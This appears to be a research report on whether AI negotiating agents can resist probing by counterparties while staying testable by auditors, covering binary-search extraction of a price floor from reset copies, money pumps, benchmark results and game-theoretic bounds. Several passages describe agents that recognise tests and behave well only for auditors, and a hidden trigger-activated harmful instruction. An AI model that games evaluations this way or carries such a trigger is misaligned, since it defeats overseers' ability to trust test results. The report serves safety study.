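# Probe resistance versus testability: can an AI agent be opaque to counterparties and still be tested for safety?

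## What does a counterparty gain by querying copies of an AI agent?

Probe resistance is how well an AI agent keeps other people from finding out, by questioning it, how it will behave. Testability is how well tests of an agent support true conclusions about its behavior in real use. The two conflict in agents that bargain or trade on someone's behalf, whether over a refund, a used bicycle or a freight contract. The owner of such an agent has a commercial reason to keep its behavior hard to predict, but its overseers (the developer, outside evaluators, regulators and anyone else entitled to inspect and correct it) have a safety reason to want it to be predictable.

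A counterparty is a person, firm or AI agent that deals with the agent and may gain at its expense. It can learn about a human negotiator only during the negotiation or from gossip, but it may be able to run an AI agent beforehand. An offline copy is an instance of the agent that someone runs outside its real task. They can reset the copy and query it again, and it won't remember the earlier queries. A probe is a query made to learn how the agent would behave rather than to do business with it.

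### Who can run a copy, and why resetting matters

A counterparty can get a copy of an agent in several ways. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters, anyone can download the same model. If the agent is a commercial product, the counterparty can subscribe to it. If the owner puts the agent on a public website that starts every conversation from a blank state, each new session is in effect a fresh copy.

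These routes reveal different things. A seller's price limit is usually in the owner's private instructions, not in the model. A counterparty with only the bare model can learn how the agent haggles, such as how fast it concedes or whether a false deadline works on it. To learn the limit, the counterparty needs access to the agent as its owner configured it, which the public website provides.

A buyer can sound out a human seller too, through a friend or under another name. But she remembers the calls, and after two or three she will probably start to bluff. The buyer also can't ask her the same question twice under the same conditions, because hearing it once has changed her. Resetting a copy of an AI agent returns it to exactly the state it was in before the first question, so the buyer can repeat the question under the same conditions.

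*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player can pay to simulate another to learn its move in advance. It assumes that the simulated AI either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't act on knowing it. Simulation sometimes helps both sides. In the paper's main example, Alice is considering an AI from a company called Bobble to manage her $100,000 of savings, but Bobble might have instructed it to steal them. If she can't check, she declines and nobody earns anything. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which it cooperates 93% of the time, and Alice and Bobble gain $16,250 and $25,000 on average. In zero-sum games, however, only the simulator benefits. Haggling over a single price is close to zero-sum, because once a sale is certain, every dollar one side gains comes from the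 other.

### Ten questions to a $700 seller

Suppose a selling agent has a reservation price of $700, the lowest price it would accept, and the buyer values the good at $900. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so they have a surplus of $200 to divide. The usual reference point is an even split, at a price of $800.

Suppose also that the buyer knows only that the seller's limit is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $1,023. The buyer starts a copy, tells it that this is the last turn, and asks whether it would sell for $511. The copy refuses, so the limit is between $512 and $1,023. The buyer resets it and asks about $767, and it accepts. The next questions are $639 (no), $703 (yes), $671, $687, $695 and $699 (no to all four), $701 (yes) and $700 (yes). Each answer halves the number of possible limits, so ten answers narrow 1,024 possibilities to one, $700. A range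 a thousand times as wide would take only about ten more questions. If the copy's answers varied from run to run, the buyer would have to repeat some questions.

Many negotiating programs hold out early and concede later. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) tests a rule-based program whose acceptance threshold falls as its turns run out. On its final turn, it accepts any offer above its floor. A buyer with a copy of the program can start at that turn instead of waiting for it, as they would have to in a live negotiation.

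In the real negotiation, the buyer now offers $701, take it or leave it. The agent is instructed to prefer any price above $700 to no sale, so it accepts. The deal might otherwise have closed at $800, in which case the buyer has saved $99.

The same search would fail against the live seller. The second question, at $767, got the first "yes", which in a real negotiation would have closed the sale at that price. Rounds are also limited. In the freight market that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues simulated, each side gets six moves.

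Live bargaining also leaks information, though less cleanly. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, trained three kinds of prediction model to guess a buyer's secret budget from the path of its offers in 3,000 synthetic negotiations. The guesses were off by no more than 5% of the range of possible budgets in 82% to 83% of cases, while always guessing the average would be that close in about 10%. But the path was unusually easy to extrapolate, because the buyers followed a formula whose offers reach the budget exactly in the final round. The models also used the whole record, including the final price, so a guess comes too late to help with that deal, though it helps with the next one.

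### Known valuations and cyclic preferences

The $700 seller's reasoning is coherent, so repairing it would not help. The seller gets a worse price because the buyer knows its valuation. It will never sell below $700, so even a perfectly informed buyer can take at most the $200 surplus.

An agent with cyclic preferences has a different and worse problem. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap a good for one it prefers. If it starts with C, a trader can sell it B for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1. The agent holds C again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. No reservation price limits the loss, which continues until the agent runs out of money or something makes it stop trading.

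Finding such a cycle takes few questions. Twenty goods make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and the trader can learn all the agent's preferences between them with one probe per pair. It then counts how many comparisons each good wins. If the preferences form a consistent ranking, the twenty totals are all different, running from 19 down to 0. If any two goods tie, the preferences contain a cycle, and some three goods in that cycle form a cycle themselves. A live agent with a memory might notice on the second lap that it has paid for the same good before. With a copy it can reset, the trader can find out in advance how many laps the agent tolerates.

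The owner could in principle benefit from removing a cycle, but not from removing a reservation price. Whether owners could remove weaknesses instead of hiding them is a question for later.

### How well do negotiating agents use what they learn?

The arithmetic above assumes a buyer who exploits the number perfectly. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured what a leaked limit costs against such a counterparty. The test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, puts an agent between a simulated client and a scripted counterparty in 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills, rents and private sales. Each situation runs under seven counterparty tactics, giving 1,764 scenarios. The script concedes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each turn, but if it detects the client's limit in one of the agent's messages, it offers exactly that amount and stays there. Because the script is deterministic,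 Liu could replay an episode with and without one disclosing sentence and compare the outcomes.

The scores run from 0, a deal at the client's limit, to 1, the best terms a faithful agent could reach. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. With one added sentence stating its limit and no other change to its strategy, it averaged 0.00. If the seller with a $700 limit could get at most $900, that would be a fall from $840 to $700.

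The zero is built into the script, which Liu describes as harsher than today's large language models (LLMs), so it is weak evidence of how much a real counterparty would take. The runs with LLM agents are somewhat more informative. For two small models, Liu appended the disclosing sentence to the agent's first message, where only the counterparty could see it. Gemma-4-E4B lost 0.30 of the scale and Qwen3.5-4B lost 0.32, counting only pairs where both versions ended in a deal and the original agent had not already told the counterparty its client's limit. Such leaks were common, occurring in 2% to 80% of episodes across 17 open-weight models, so a buyer facing the worst of these models would have little need to query a copy.

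The closest test suggests that an LLM buyer often would not behave like Liu's script. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had LLMs bargain with themselves over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap, and varied which side knew the other's reservation price. Two conditions match the $700 example, one where neither side knows the other's reservation price and one where only the buyer does. Each had 80 negotiations per model.

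| Model on both sides | Buyer's share of the surplus, neither side knows | Buyer's share, buyer knows the seller's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.4% | 34.5% |

Knowing the seller's limit made all of these buyers worse off. In the running example, they would pay roughly $830, more than under an even split. Bargaining theory predicts the opposite. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, with the informed buyer drifting towards the uninformed seller's high opening price even though it knows the seller would accept less.

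Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar failure in a more complex setting and traced where it happens. Their agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each side had its own randomly drawn weights on those terms. Depending on the condition, the buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. The main runs used Qwen3-235B-A22B, and a second set used DeepSeek-R1. Scores again ran from 0 at the walk-away point to 1 at the ideal outcome.

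When only the seller had the list, the seller's score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. When only the buyer had it, the buyer gained 0.016, about one standard error. The agents had understood the information, since their written reasoning named the other side's priorities early and the accuracy of informed buyers passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation. But they then gave the other side what it wanted without asking for much in return, and the final price followed the first price anyone mentioned far more closely than it followed either side's weights. Making the agents write out a concession and a matching demand before each offer didn't help. These results may not fully apply to the $700 seller, because a list of priorities is harder to exploit than a price floor, requiring trades across several terms instead of naming one number.

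However, some LLMs do negotiate better when they know their counterpart's hidden type. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set LLMs against a scripted counterpart for which they could compute the best possible strategy. Telling the models the counterpart's hidden type (its reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance) closed about 2% of the gap to the best strategy for GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, about 71% for Claude Opus 4.6, and all of it for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20.

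Claude Opus 4.7 therefore failed to use the information in one experiment and used it fully in the other. Zhang and colleagues ran models at their highest reasoning setting, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues left extended reasoning off for the Claude models, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 did reason in the bargaining over rice and soap and still did worse. The opponent seems the more likely cause. The scripted counterpart concedes by formula towards its limit, whereas an LLM seller can open with a high price and pull the buyer up to it.

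A counterparty can also train its own agent against a copy. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as a buyer that was given the seller's limit and rewarded for its own profit. It trained against an unchanged Qwen3-8B seller, the same opponent it then met in the test, so in effect it practised on a copy. The trained buyer's price was lower than the untrained buyer's by about 0.45 of the surplus, or about $90 in the running example. Some of that gain came from tougher bargaining in general, since the same trained buyers also lowered the price by 0.12 to 0.21 of the surplus when neither side was given the other's limit. A training run took at most a day on eight graphics processors, which is well within the means of a firm that negotiates often.

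The exploiter doesn't have to be a language model either. In the freight market studied by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, nine LLMs of 1 to 72 billion parameters lost significantly to the two strongest purpose-built programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. These models were modest by current standards, and the programs had no inside knowledge of their rivals. But a buyer who already knows the seller's floor could use a much simpler program, such as a script that keeps offering $701. This would work if the seller's agent gives in, which the buyer can check beforehand on a copy.

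In these experiments, only the negotiators that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained had a copy of their opponent to practise on. In the others, the informed side received a fact about its opponent and had to work out on its own how to use it. An agent can also practise without any training, using a method from *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent builds an imitation of its opponent from earlier rounds, tries several candidate moves against it, and makes the move that turned out best. The paper reports significant gains over repeated negotiations, while models that only read the record of past rounds mostly failed to improve. A counterparty with a real copy could test its moves against the copy instead of an imitation. The results for LLMs that had only a fact therefore probably understate what such a counterparty could do,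 and the lower prices that the trained buyer obtained also suggest this.

### The owner's defences and the auditor's questions

An owner who takes this threat seriously can reach for an opacity defence, meaning any training or design that makes probes less informative. There are three main kinds:

- Randomising: the agent's responses vary by chance, so that one answer from a copy no longer settles what the live agent will do.
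- Withholding: the agent, or the company that serves it, declines to answer questions that look like attempts to map its limits.
- Detecting copies: the agent picks up signs that it is running outside its real task, and responds differently when it finds them.

An auditor tests the agent for an overseer to learn whether it is safe. The auditor cares less about the $700 itself than about whether the agent will respect that limit under pressure, whether it lies about the condition of the goods, whether it would fix prices with a rival seller's agent, and whether its test answers hold for real sales. To find out, the auditor must ask many questions of an agent that doesn't remember the previous ones, which is also how the buyer found the $700. Liu's replay probed an offline copy by running one episode twice, changing a single sentence between runs. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used the same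 kind of access to compare their profit-trained negotiators with the untrained model on identical scenarios, and found that the training had made them less honest as well as tougher.

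## Why do the same queries serve both an exploiter and a safety auditor?

The ten questions that uncovered the $700 seller's limit would work just as well for an auditor. This follows from four premises about the agent and the two parties questioning it, the auditor and an exploiter (a counterparty that probes the agent to gain at its expense):

1. They question the same agent, and its answers depend only on what it sees and on its own randomness.
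2. They can send it the same queries.
3. Nothing the agent sees tells it which of them is asking.
4. Neither has any other source of information about the agent.

If all four hold, the exploiter can copy the auditor's questions word for word, and the agent will give both the same answers because it can't tell them apart. If the agent randomises, the answers may differ, but each possible answer has the same probability for both. Since neither knows anything else about the agent, both can draw the same conclusions from the answers, with the same chance of being wrong. A defence that makes the exploiter's conclusions less reliable therefore makes the auditor's less reliable too.

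Researchers have met versions of this problem in several fields. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) deals with systems that explain a decision by describing what would have changed it. Such explanations help the person affected, but they also help anyone who wants to copy the model. The usual defence is to monitor queries for suspicious patterns, which an auditor's systematic questions could easily match. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the same conflict in AI companies' terms of service, which deter malicious users but also make good-faith researchers afraid of losing their accounts.

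Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, note that the owner of an agent that others can simulate might obfuscate its design when facing an adversary, or make it easier to analyze when seeking trust. The closest statement of the dilemma is in a fairness auditing paper, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), which describes a "fundamental trade-off between model confidentiality and reliable auditing". An auditor can test a model by reconstructing it from its answers, and a thief could use the same method to copy it.

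### When the agent has a faint idea who is asking

An agent usually sees more than the words of a query. It may see the time, an account name, or whether its payment tool connects to a real bank. If these cues differ slightly between auditors and exploiters, the agent can treat the two groups slightly differently.

The total variation distance (d) between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a list of possible cues, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the cues' probabilities. Suppose that 31% of auditors' sessions and 30% of exploiters' sessions take place at night, and that the sessions are otherwise alike. Then d = ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. Srivastava (2026) derives in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that the best possible guess between two equally likely sources is wrong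 with probability (1 − d)/2, so the agent would be right about who is asking at most 50.5% of the time.

The same number limits how differently the agent can answer. Take any result of a query, such as "the copy accepts $767", and let g(c) be the probability of that result when the agent sees cue c. This probability is the same for both questioners, because they send the same query to the same agent. Let A(c) and E(c) be the probabilities that an auditor's session and an exploiter's session produce c. The auditor gets the result with probability Σ A(c)g(c) and the exploiter with probability Σ E(c)g(c), so the difference is

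Σ [A(c) − E(c)] g(c).

Since g(c) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when g(c) is 1 for every cue that is more common with auditors and 0 for every other cue. The sum then equals the total by which A exceeds E on those cues, which is d. If the copy accepts $767 from an auditor 90% of the time, it must accept that amount from an exploiter between 89% and 91% of the time.

Suppose the auditor and the exploiter each run n independent sessions. One can pair their sessions so that the cues in each pair match with probability 1 − d, a technique called coupling. All n pairs match with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. When they do, and the agent's random choices are paired too, both questioners get identical answers. The probability of any result therefore differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, which is at most n × d. This holds even if the questioners base each question on earlier answers, because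 two people who follow the same plan and have heard the same answers will ask the same question next. Srivastava uses this pairing argument to prove the limit for independent samples.

| Sessions (d = 0.01) | Largest possible difference, 1 − 0.99ⁿ | Simpler limit, n × d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |

So if a ten-question plan finds a seller's limit 95% of the time for auditors, it does so at least 85% of the time for exploiters.

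After 100 sessions the permitted difference is large, but whether an agent could achieve it depends on the kind of cue. Suppose one in a hundred of the auditor's sessions carries an account name that no exploiter ever has. The name has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 sessions, and the agent could answer honestly only when it appears. Suppose instead that the cue is a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time for auditors and 49.5% for exploiters. Again d is 0.01, but even an agent that remembered all 100 flips could create a difference of only about 8 percentage points. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves that any estimate based only on the single-session distances must leave such a gap, which grows roughly with the square root of n. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) adds that both extremes can occur,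 up to constant factors, even when all the sessions are statistically alike.

Measuring d is hard because nobody has a full list of the cues an agent picks up. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates the distance between an agent's evaluation tasks and its deployment tasks by sorting both into predefined categories and comparing how often each category occurs. An auditor could do the same with cues, but would miss any difference within a category. For example, if one category is "office hours", the estimate would miss that an audit script always starts exactly on the hour.

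A large d would let the agent be open with auditors and closed to exploiters, but it would also let the agent behave well only for auditors. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks, tests included, then passing every test cuts the odds that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant can recognize the tests and behave well in them, passing them is no evidence that the assistant is aligned.

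*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) simulates an extreme case with two artificial models, each run for 100,000 episodes per condition. During evaluation, when a cue was always present, both failed in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. In deployment, where the cue was sometimes missing, one failed in 0.024% of episodes and the other in 48%. The second model was built to depend on the cue, so the simulation doesn't show how common such models are. Averaging results over both settings would not identify such a model. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives the example of a model that always behaves well in test-like settings and never in deployment-like ones, which has the same average score as a model that behaves well half the time in each.

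### Are they asking the same agent the same things?

An owner could also give the auditor a different agent from the deployed one that the exploiter queries. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer may have an incentive to swap model versions between evaluation and commercial use, because the version that does best in one may not do best in the other.

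An agent's answers alone may not reveal that one of its components has been swapped. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took agents built on small open models and changed one component at a time, such as the model, the standing instructions or the list of tools. They chose changes that would mostly preserve the answers under test. GPT-5-nano, acting as a judge, accepted 94.1% of the altered agents' answers and 99.7% of the originals'. In one case, they added a harmful instruction that took effect only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. The altered agent made the same decisions as the original on the entire ordinary test suite, but on 58 questions containing the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful.

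Su and colleagues propose computing a cryptographic hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the component does, and comparing it with the hash the owner declared. This caught every change to a listed component without querying the agent. It missed changes to unlisted items, such as the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

If a negotiating agent's owner published one of these fingerprints for the seller's instructions, a buyer who knew everything in them except the price limit could compute the fingerprint for each of the 1,024 possible limits and see which one matched. Adding a secret random string to the instructions before computing the fingerprint would prevent this.

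Safety testers often try to ensure that they can send the same queries as an exploiter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI assistant's safeguards are good enough. It recommends that the people testing those safeguards have at least the same means as the novice misusers they stand in for. The testers therefore need to be able to send any query those misusers would send.

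Rules against probing can stop independent auditors while exploiters carry on, so that the queries serve only the exploiters. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who hold back because they fear suspension or a lawsuit. Someone who already intends to cheat has less reason to obey the terms of service, and may not mind opening a second account.

### Facts that only one of them wants

Even if an exploiter can learn everything an auditor can, it may not gain from all of it. For example, an auditor may want to know whether an agent selling a used bicycle lies about rust. That has little to do with the lowest price the agent would accept, so the owner can be open about whether the agent lies about rust while keeping that price secret.

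In this report, a fact is separable if an auditor can establish it through queries whose answers would not help an exploiter, and inseparable otherwise. Bucknall and colleagues use a related test for developers and evaluators: a privacy problem exists when one side requires information that the other wants to keep private. Sometimes a small change removes the problem. For example, an evaluator needs to know which version of a model it tested. A precise description of the version might reveal trade secrets, but an arbitrary ID number would identify the version without describing it.

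An auditor can test the $700 seller without learning its secret limit by giving a copy an invented limit, say $430, and checking whether the copy ever sells for less. This assumes that the agent treats $430 as it would treat $700, which seems reasonable for a price. The assumption is riskier for instructions about how to deal with people, where a small change in wording might change the agent's conduct.

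Fairness audits are a more developed example. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study an auditor who wants to know how much more often a model approves one group than another. The auditor doesn't have to learn how the model decides. However complicated the model is, random sampling estimates the difference to within ε after on the order of 1/ε² queries, so a precision of five percentage points takes hundreds of queries.

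Ajarra and Basu restrict the answers as well. Their auditor presents people from different groups and learns only which of them the model favours, if any, without seeing the individual decisions. They measure the leak in bits, based on how far the answers narrow down the set of possible models. Going from 1,000 candidates to 20 leaks log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits. By the same measure, the ten questions to the $700 seller leaked the whole secret, 10 bits. In tests on credit, criminal-justice and student data, the method usually estimated unfairness accurately while many candidate models still fitted the answers. But it protects the model only if exploiters can't get individual decisions another way, such as by applying for loans.

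Separation also becomes harder when the auditor distrusts the owner. A company could pass an audit and then switch to another model that agrees with the first on every question the auditor asked. In an example from Yan and Zhang, the auditor has seen the decisions for half of one group, and the company can shift the measured disparity by up to 50 percentage points by changing the decisions for the other half. Ruling this out can take more queries than estimating the disparity, because the auditor has to learn more about the model. Yan and Zhang also cite a result by Goldwasser and colleagues on the related problem of checking that a model is close to the best of its kind. Checking takes less work than learning the model from scratch for some kinds of model, but just as much for others.

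### Facts that both of them want

Auditors and exploiters look for some of the same weaknesses. An auditor may test whether a false deadline or flattery makes the agent concede, or whether the agent will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with. A query that demonstrates one of these weaknesses is also a way to exploit it.

With cyclic preferences, an auditor largely cannot learn whether the weakness exists without also learning enough to exploit it. To prove that an agent's preferences among 20 goods contain no cycle, the auditor must compare at least 180 of the 190 pairs, because if any more were left out, some combination of the missing answers could complete a cycle. By then it has learned at least 51 of the 61 bits in a full ranking of the goods. A counterparty could use that ranking to see which goods the agent would give up for the least in return, although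 the negotiators that Cosentino and colleagues tested made poor use of such lists.

An auditor who only needs to know that cycles are rare can ask far fewer questions. Twenty goods form 1,140 possible triples. If 5% of these were cycles, checking 60 at random would find at least one about 95% of the time. But a cycle found this way is a working money pump, and an exploiter who ran the same check would probably find one too.

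Keeping the audit report secret doesn't solve this, because the exploiter can run the test itself. How much the exploiter gains depends more on what the test finds. If the agent's preferences have no cycles and it ignores false deadlines, an exploiter who confirms this gains little beyond the preference ranking. The conflict over inseparable facts is therefore sharpest while the agent still has a weakness. An auditor who finds the weakness first can ask the owner to remove it.

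### Budgets and other sources

An exploiter and an auditor who can ask the same questions may not be able to ask the same number of them. The exploiter often needs to find only one useful fact, while the auditor has to rule out many bad ones. Finding the $700 took ten questions. An auditor needs about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a lie that the agent tells in one negotiation in 10,000, by a formula that Srivastava gives for random sampling (ln(1/0.05) divided by 0.0001).

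Charging for each session is therefore an awkward defence, because the auditor pays far more than the buyer. At one cent per session, the buyer pays ten cents for ten sessions and saves $99, while the auditor pays $300 for 30,000. A charge might still protect facts that take many queries to find, because a buyer won't spend more than a deal is worth and a regulator can. But finding a reservation price takes too few queries for this to work, and a buyer that meets the same agent thousands of times can spread the cost over all its deals.

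Overseers may also have sources that exploiters lack. An auditor who can read the owner's instructions will find the $700 there without asking the agent. Bucknall and colleagues list other sources for evaluators, including the model's internal activity, its training data, and a version of it without safeguards. Access to these varies a good deal. The independent researchers Longpre and colleagues describe mostly have the same access as the public, so they can learn little about the agent that an exploiter couldn't.

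The exploiter may be a buyer that has dealt with the agent before and has a record of its offers. Rani's models could usually predict a secret budget from such a record, so an auditor who sees only fresh test sessions would know less than the buyer.

### What a way out has to change

Any scheme that informs overseers but not counterparties has to violate at least one of the four premises. Randomising doesn't do so by itself, because the first premise already allows for randomness. It may still hide different things from the two sides, since the exploiter often cares about what the agent will do on one occasion and the auditor about its probabilities over many (see the next section). The premise that both can send the same queries fails if a provider answers some users and refuses others, which the section on withholding covers.

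Two later sections discuss the premise that the agent can't tell who is asking, one on agents that detect they are running as an offline copy and one on auditors who present credentials. The section on the model's internals and reasoning discusses the premise that neither side has a source of information other than queries.

An owner can also leave all four premises in place and accept that exploiters will learn whatever auditors learn. The question then is whether the owner can protect the agent without making it opaque, by removing its weaknesses or limiting what anyone can gain from knowing them.

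## What does random behaviour hide, and from whom?

An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action in each situation. Its realised action is the one it takes on a particular occasion. If an agent randomises, an auditor and a counterparty trying to exploit it have the same chance of getting each answer when they ask the same questions. But the auditor mostly wants to know the policy, while the counterparty sometimes needs to know the realised action, which randomness can hide even from someone who knows the whole policy.

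In a 2024 paper on unpredictable randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difference between knowing an agent's policy and foreseeing its actions. A robot uses a random number generator to play each move a third of the time. Knowing this policy doesn't help an opponent, but an opponent who can foresee the robot's next move wins every round.

For this to work, the robot has to make its draw during play. If its owner rolls a die the night before and sends a robot that always plays rock, anyone who sees the policy knows the move. A similar problem arises when an agent takes its random numbers from software that starts from a stored number, the seed. Anyone who copies the agent and its seed can run the copy ahead and see what the live agent will draw. Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 paper assumed that a simulator could foresee the draw. The 2024 paper instead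 allows the agent a source of randomness that the simulator can't predict, such as a physical device.

### Passwords and spot checks

The 2023 paper includes an example in which one side's ability to foresee a random choice hurts both. Alice proposes a joint project that would earn her and Bob 100 each. Bob would keep his earnings in an account with a random four-letter password. Alice could try to guess it, gaining 200 if she were right but going to jail, a payoff of −999, if she were wrong. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she wouldn't try, and Bob accepts the project. But if she could easily foresee which password he will pick, she would take the money. Bob expects this and declines, so each misses out on the 100 they would have earned.

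If Alice could see only Bob's policy, she would learn that he picks a password at random, and the project would go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to prove that in some games, letting one player see the other's policy creates an equilibrium that is better for both than any they had before, while letting that player foresee the other's action does not (Theorem 5.11). An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Their proof adds a password stage to a game about trust. Three passwords are enough, because Alice loses twice as much from a wrong guess as she wins from a right one. A blind guess is right a third of the time, so on average she loses as much as a right guess would have won.

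Randomly chosen passwords are the best case for reconciling probe resistance with testability. An auditor can run copies of the agent and confirm that it picks passwords uniformly at random and doesn't plan to steal. A counterparty can run the same copies and still not get into the account. A footnote in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same point, that assuring someone you plan no betrayal shouldn't require giving them your bank password.

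Some commercial secrets, like passwords, can stay secret even when others know how they were chosen. Suppose an agent buys parts for a factory and opens one delivery in five, chosen at random. A supplier who knows the 20% rate still can't tell which deliveries it could safely fill with scrap. An auditor who runs a copy of the agent 1,000 times can estimate the inspection rate with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and can check whether the agent inspects some suppliers more often for a bad reason.

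### When Alice can't foresee whether the agent will cheat

Hiding the draw has a drawback when the counterparty is deciding whether to trust the agent. In the 2024 paper's main example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's agent, which would use it to make a profit of $40,000. The agent can then cooperate by splitting the profit evenly with her, or defect by keeping her money. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are below. Only the first and last rows apply for now.

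| Alice's choice | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | Each gains 20 | Alice loses 100, Bob gains 100 |
| Partial trust | Each gains 10 | Alice loses 25, Bob gains 25 |
| Walk out | Neither gains | Neither gains |

If Alice can't examine the agent, Bob does best to send one that defects, so she walks out and nobody earns anything.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to foresee the agent's action. As in the Alice and Bobble example, the equilibrium is one in which Alice sometimes skips the check and Bob sometimes sends an agent that will defect. Let d be the probability that the agent defects. In thousands of dollars, blind trust earns Alice 20 − 120d on average, and checking earns her 20(1 − d) − 2, because she walks out whenever she foresees a defection. The two are equal when d is 2%. Bob earns 20 by cooperating, or 100 times the probability of blind trust by defecting,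 so he is indifferent when Alice trusts blindly 20% of the time and checks otherwise. Alice then gains $17,600 on average and Bob $20,000. (The equilibrium figures here and in the next table are this report's calculations from the published payoffs.) The 2023 paper proves that cheap foresight can help both sides in any game where distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, except games with certain ties in the payoffs.

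If Alice can see only the policy, this equilibrium disappears. If Bob planned to send an agent that always cooperates, he could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still lend to it. He can keep lowering the rate until her expected gain from lending is zero. At a cooperation rate of p, that gain is 20p − 100(1 − p), which is zero when p = 100/120, or about 83%.

At 85%, Alice would just recover the $2,000 she pays to look at the agent. But she has already spent that money by the time she knows the rate, so she lends at anything above 83%, and Bob has no reason to offer more. Alice can work this out beforehand, so she doesn't pay to look. She can then only trust blindly or walk out, as if she had no access to the agent, and she walks out.

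### Partial trust, and agents that move second

Alice does better if she has a safer way to lend. In the paper's second version of the game, she can register the business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks, and the agent can't tell whether she has. This partial trust halves the gains from cooperation but cuts her loss from a theft to $25,000.

Bob can again lower the agent's cooperation from 100%, but now he has a reason to stop earlier. Full trust is worth 120p − 100 to Alice and partial trust 35p − 25. The two are equal at p = 75/85, or about 88%. If Alice has seen the policy, she trusts Bob fully just above that rate, and he makes about $29,000. Once the rate falls below it, she switches to partial trust, and he can make at most about $14,000.

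In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88% agent and occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes pays to check which agent he sent, and otherwise partially trusts it without checking. When checking costs $2,000, Bob sends the defecting agent 8% of the time and Alice checks 31% of the time.

| What Alice can pay to learn | Ways she can lend | How often the agent cooperates | Alice's average gain | Bob's average gain |
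|---|---|---|---|---|
| The realised action | Full, with or without partial | 98% | $17,600 | $20,000 |
| The policy | Full only | No loan | $0 | $0 |
| The policy | Full or partial | 81% | $3,400 | $17,200 |

Even where seeing the policy saves the deal, Alice gains about a fifth of what she would gain by foreseeing the action. Bob is also slightly worse off than if she could foresee it, although the randomness hid his own agent's draw.

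The rescue also depends on the agent not knowing how far Alice trusts it. If it knew, Bob could have it steal every time she gave partial trust and cooperate 83% of the time when she gave full trust. Partial trust would then be worthless to her, and the deal would collapse as before. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this in Theorem 5.1. If the agent sees the other player's move before choosing its own, and never picks a response that both of them could improve on, then letting that player see the agent's policy creates no equilibrium that is better for both. The agent can respond as harshly as possible to every move but one, and make the remaining move barely worth choosing.

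In many sales, as in the model, the buyer pays first and the seller's agent sees the payment before deciding whether to ship what it promised. If the model is right, publishing the agent's policy wouldn't make buyers trust it. The model covers a single deal with no courts, refunds or reputation, any of which could change the result. Kovařík and colleagues also find that seeing the policy does help in a class of games where the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. They show that deciding whether it helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so there is probably no quick general test.

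### Auditors who see a sample of actions

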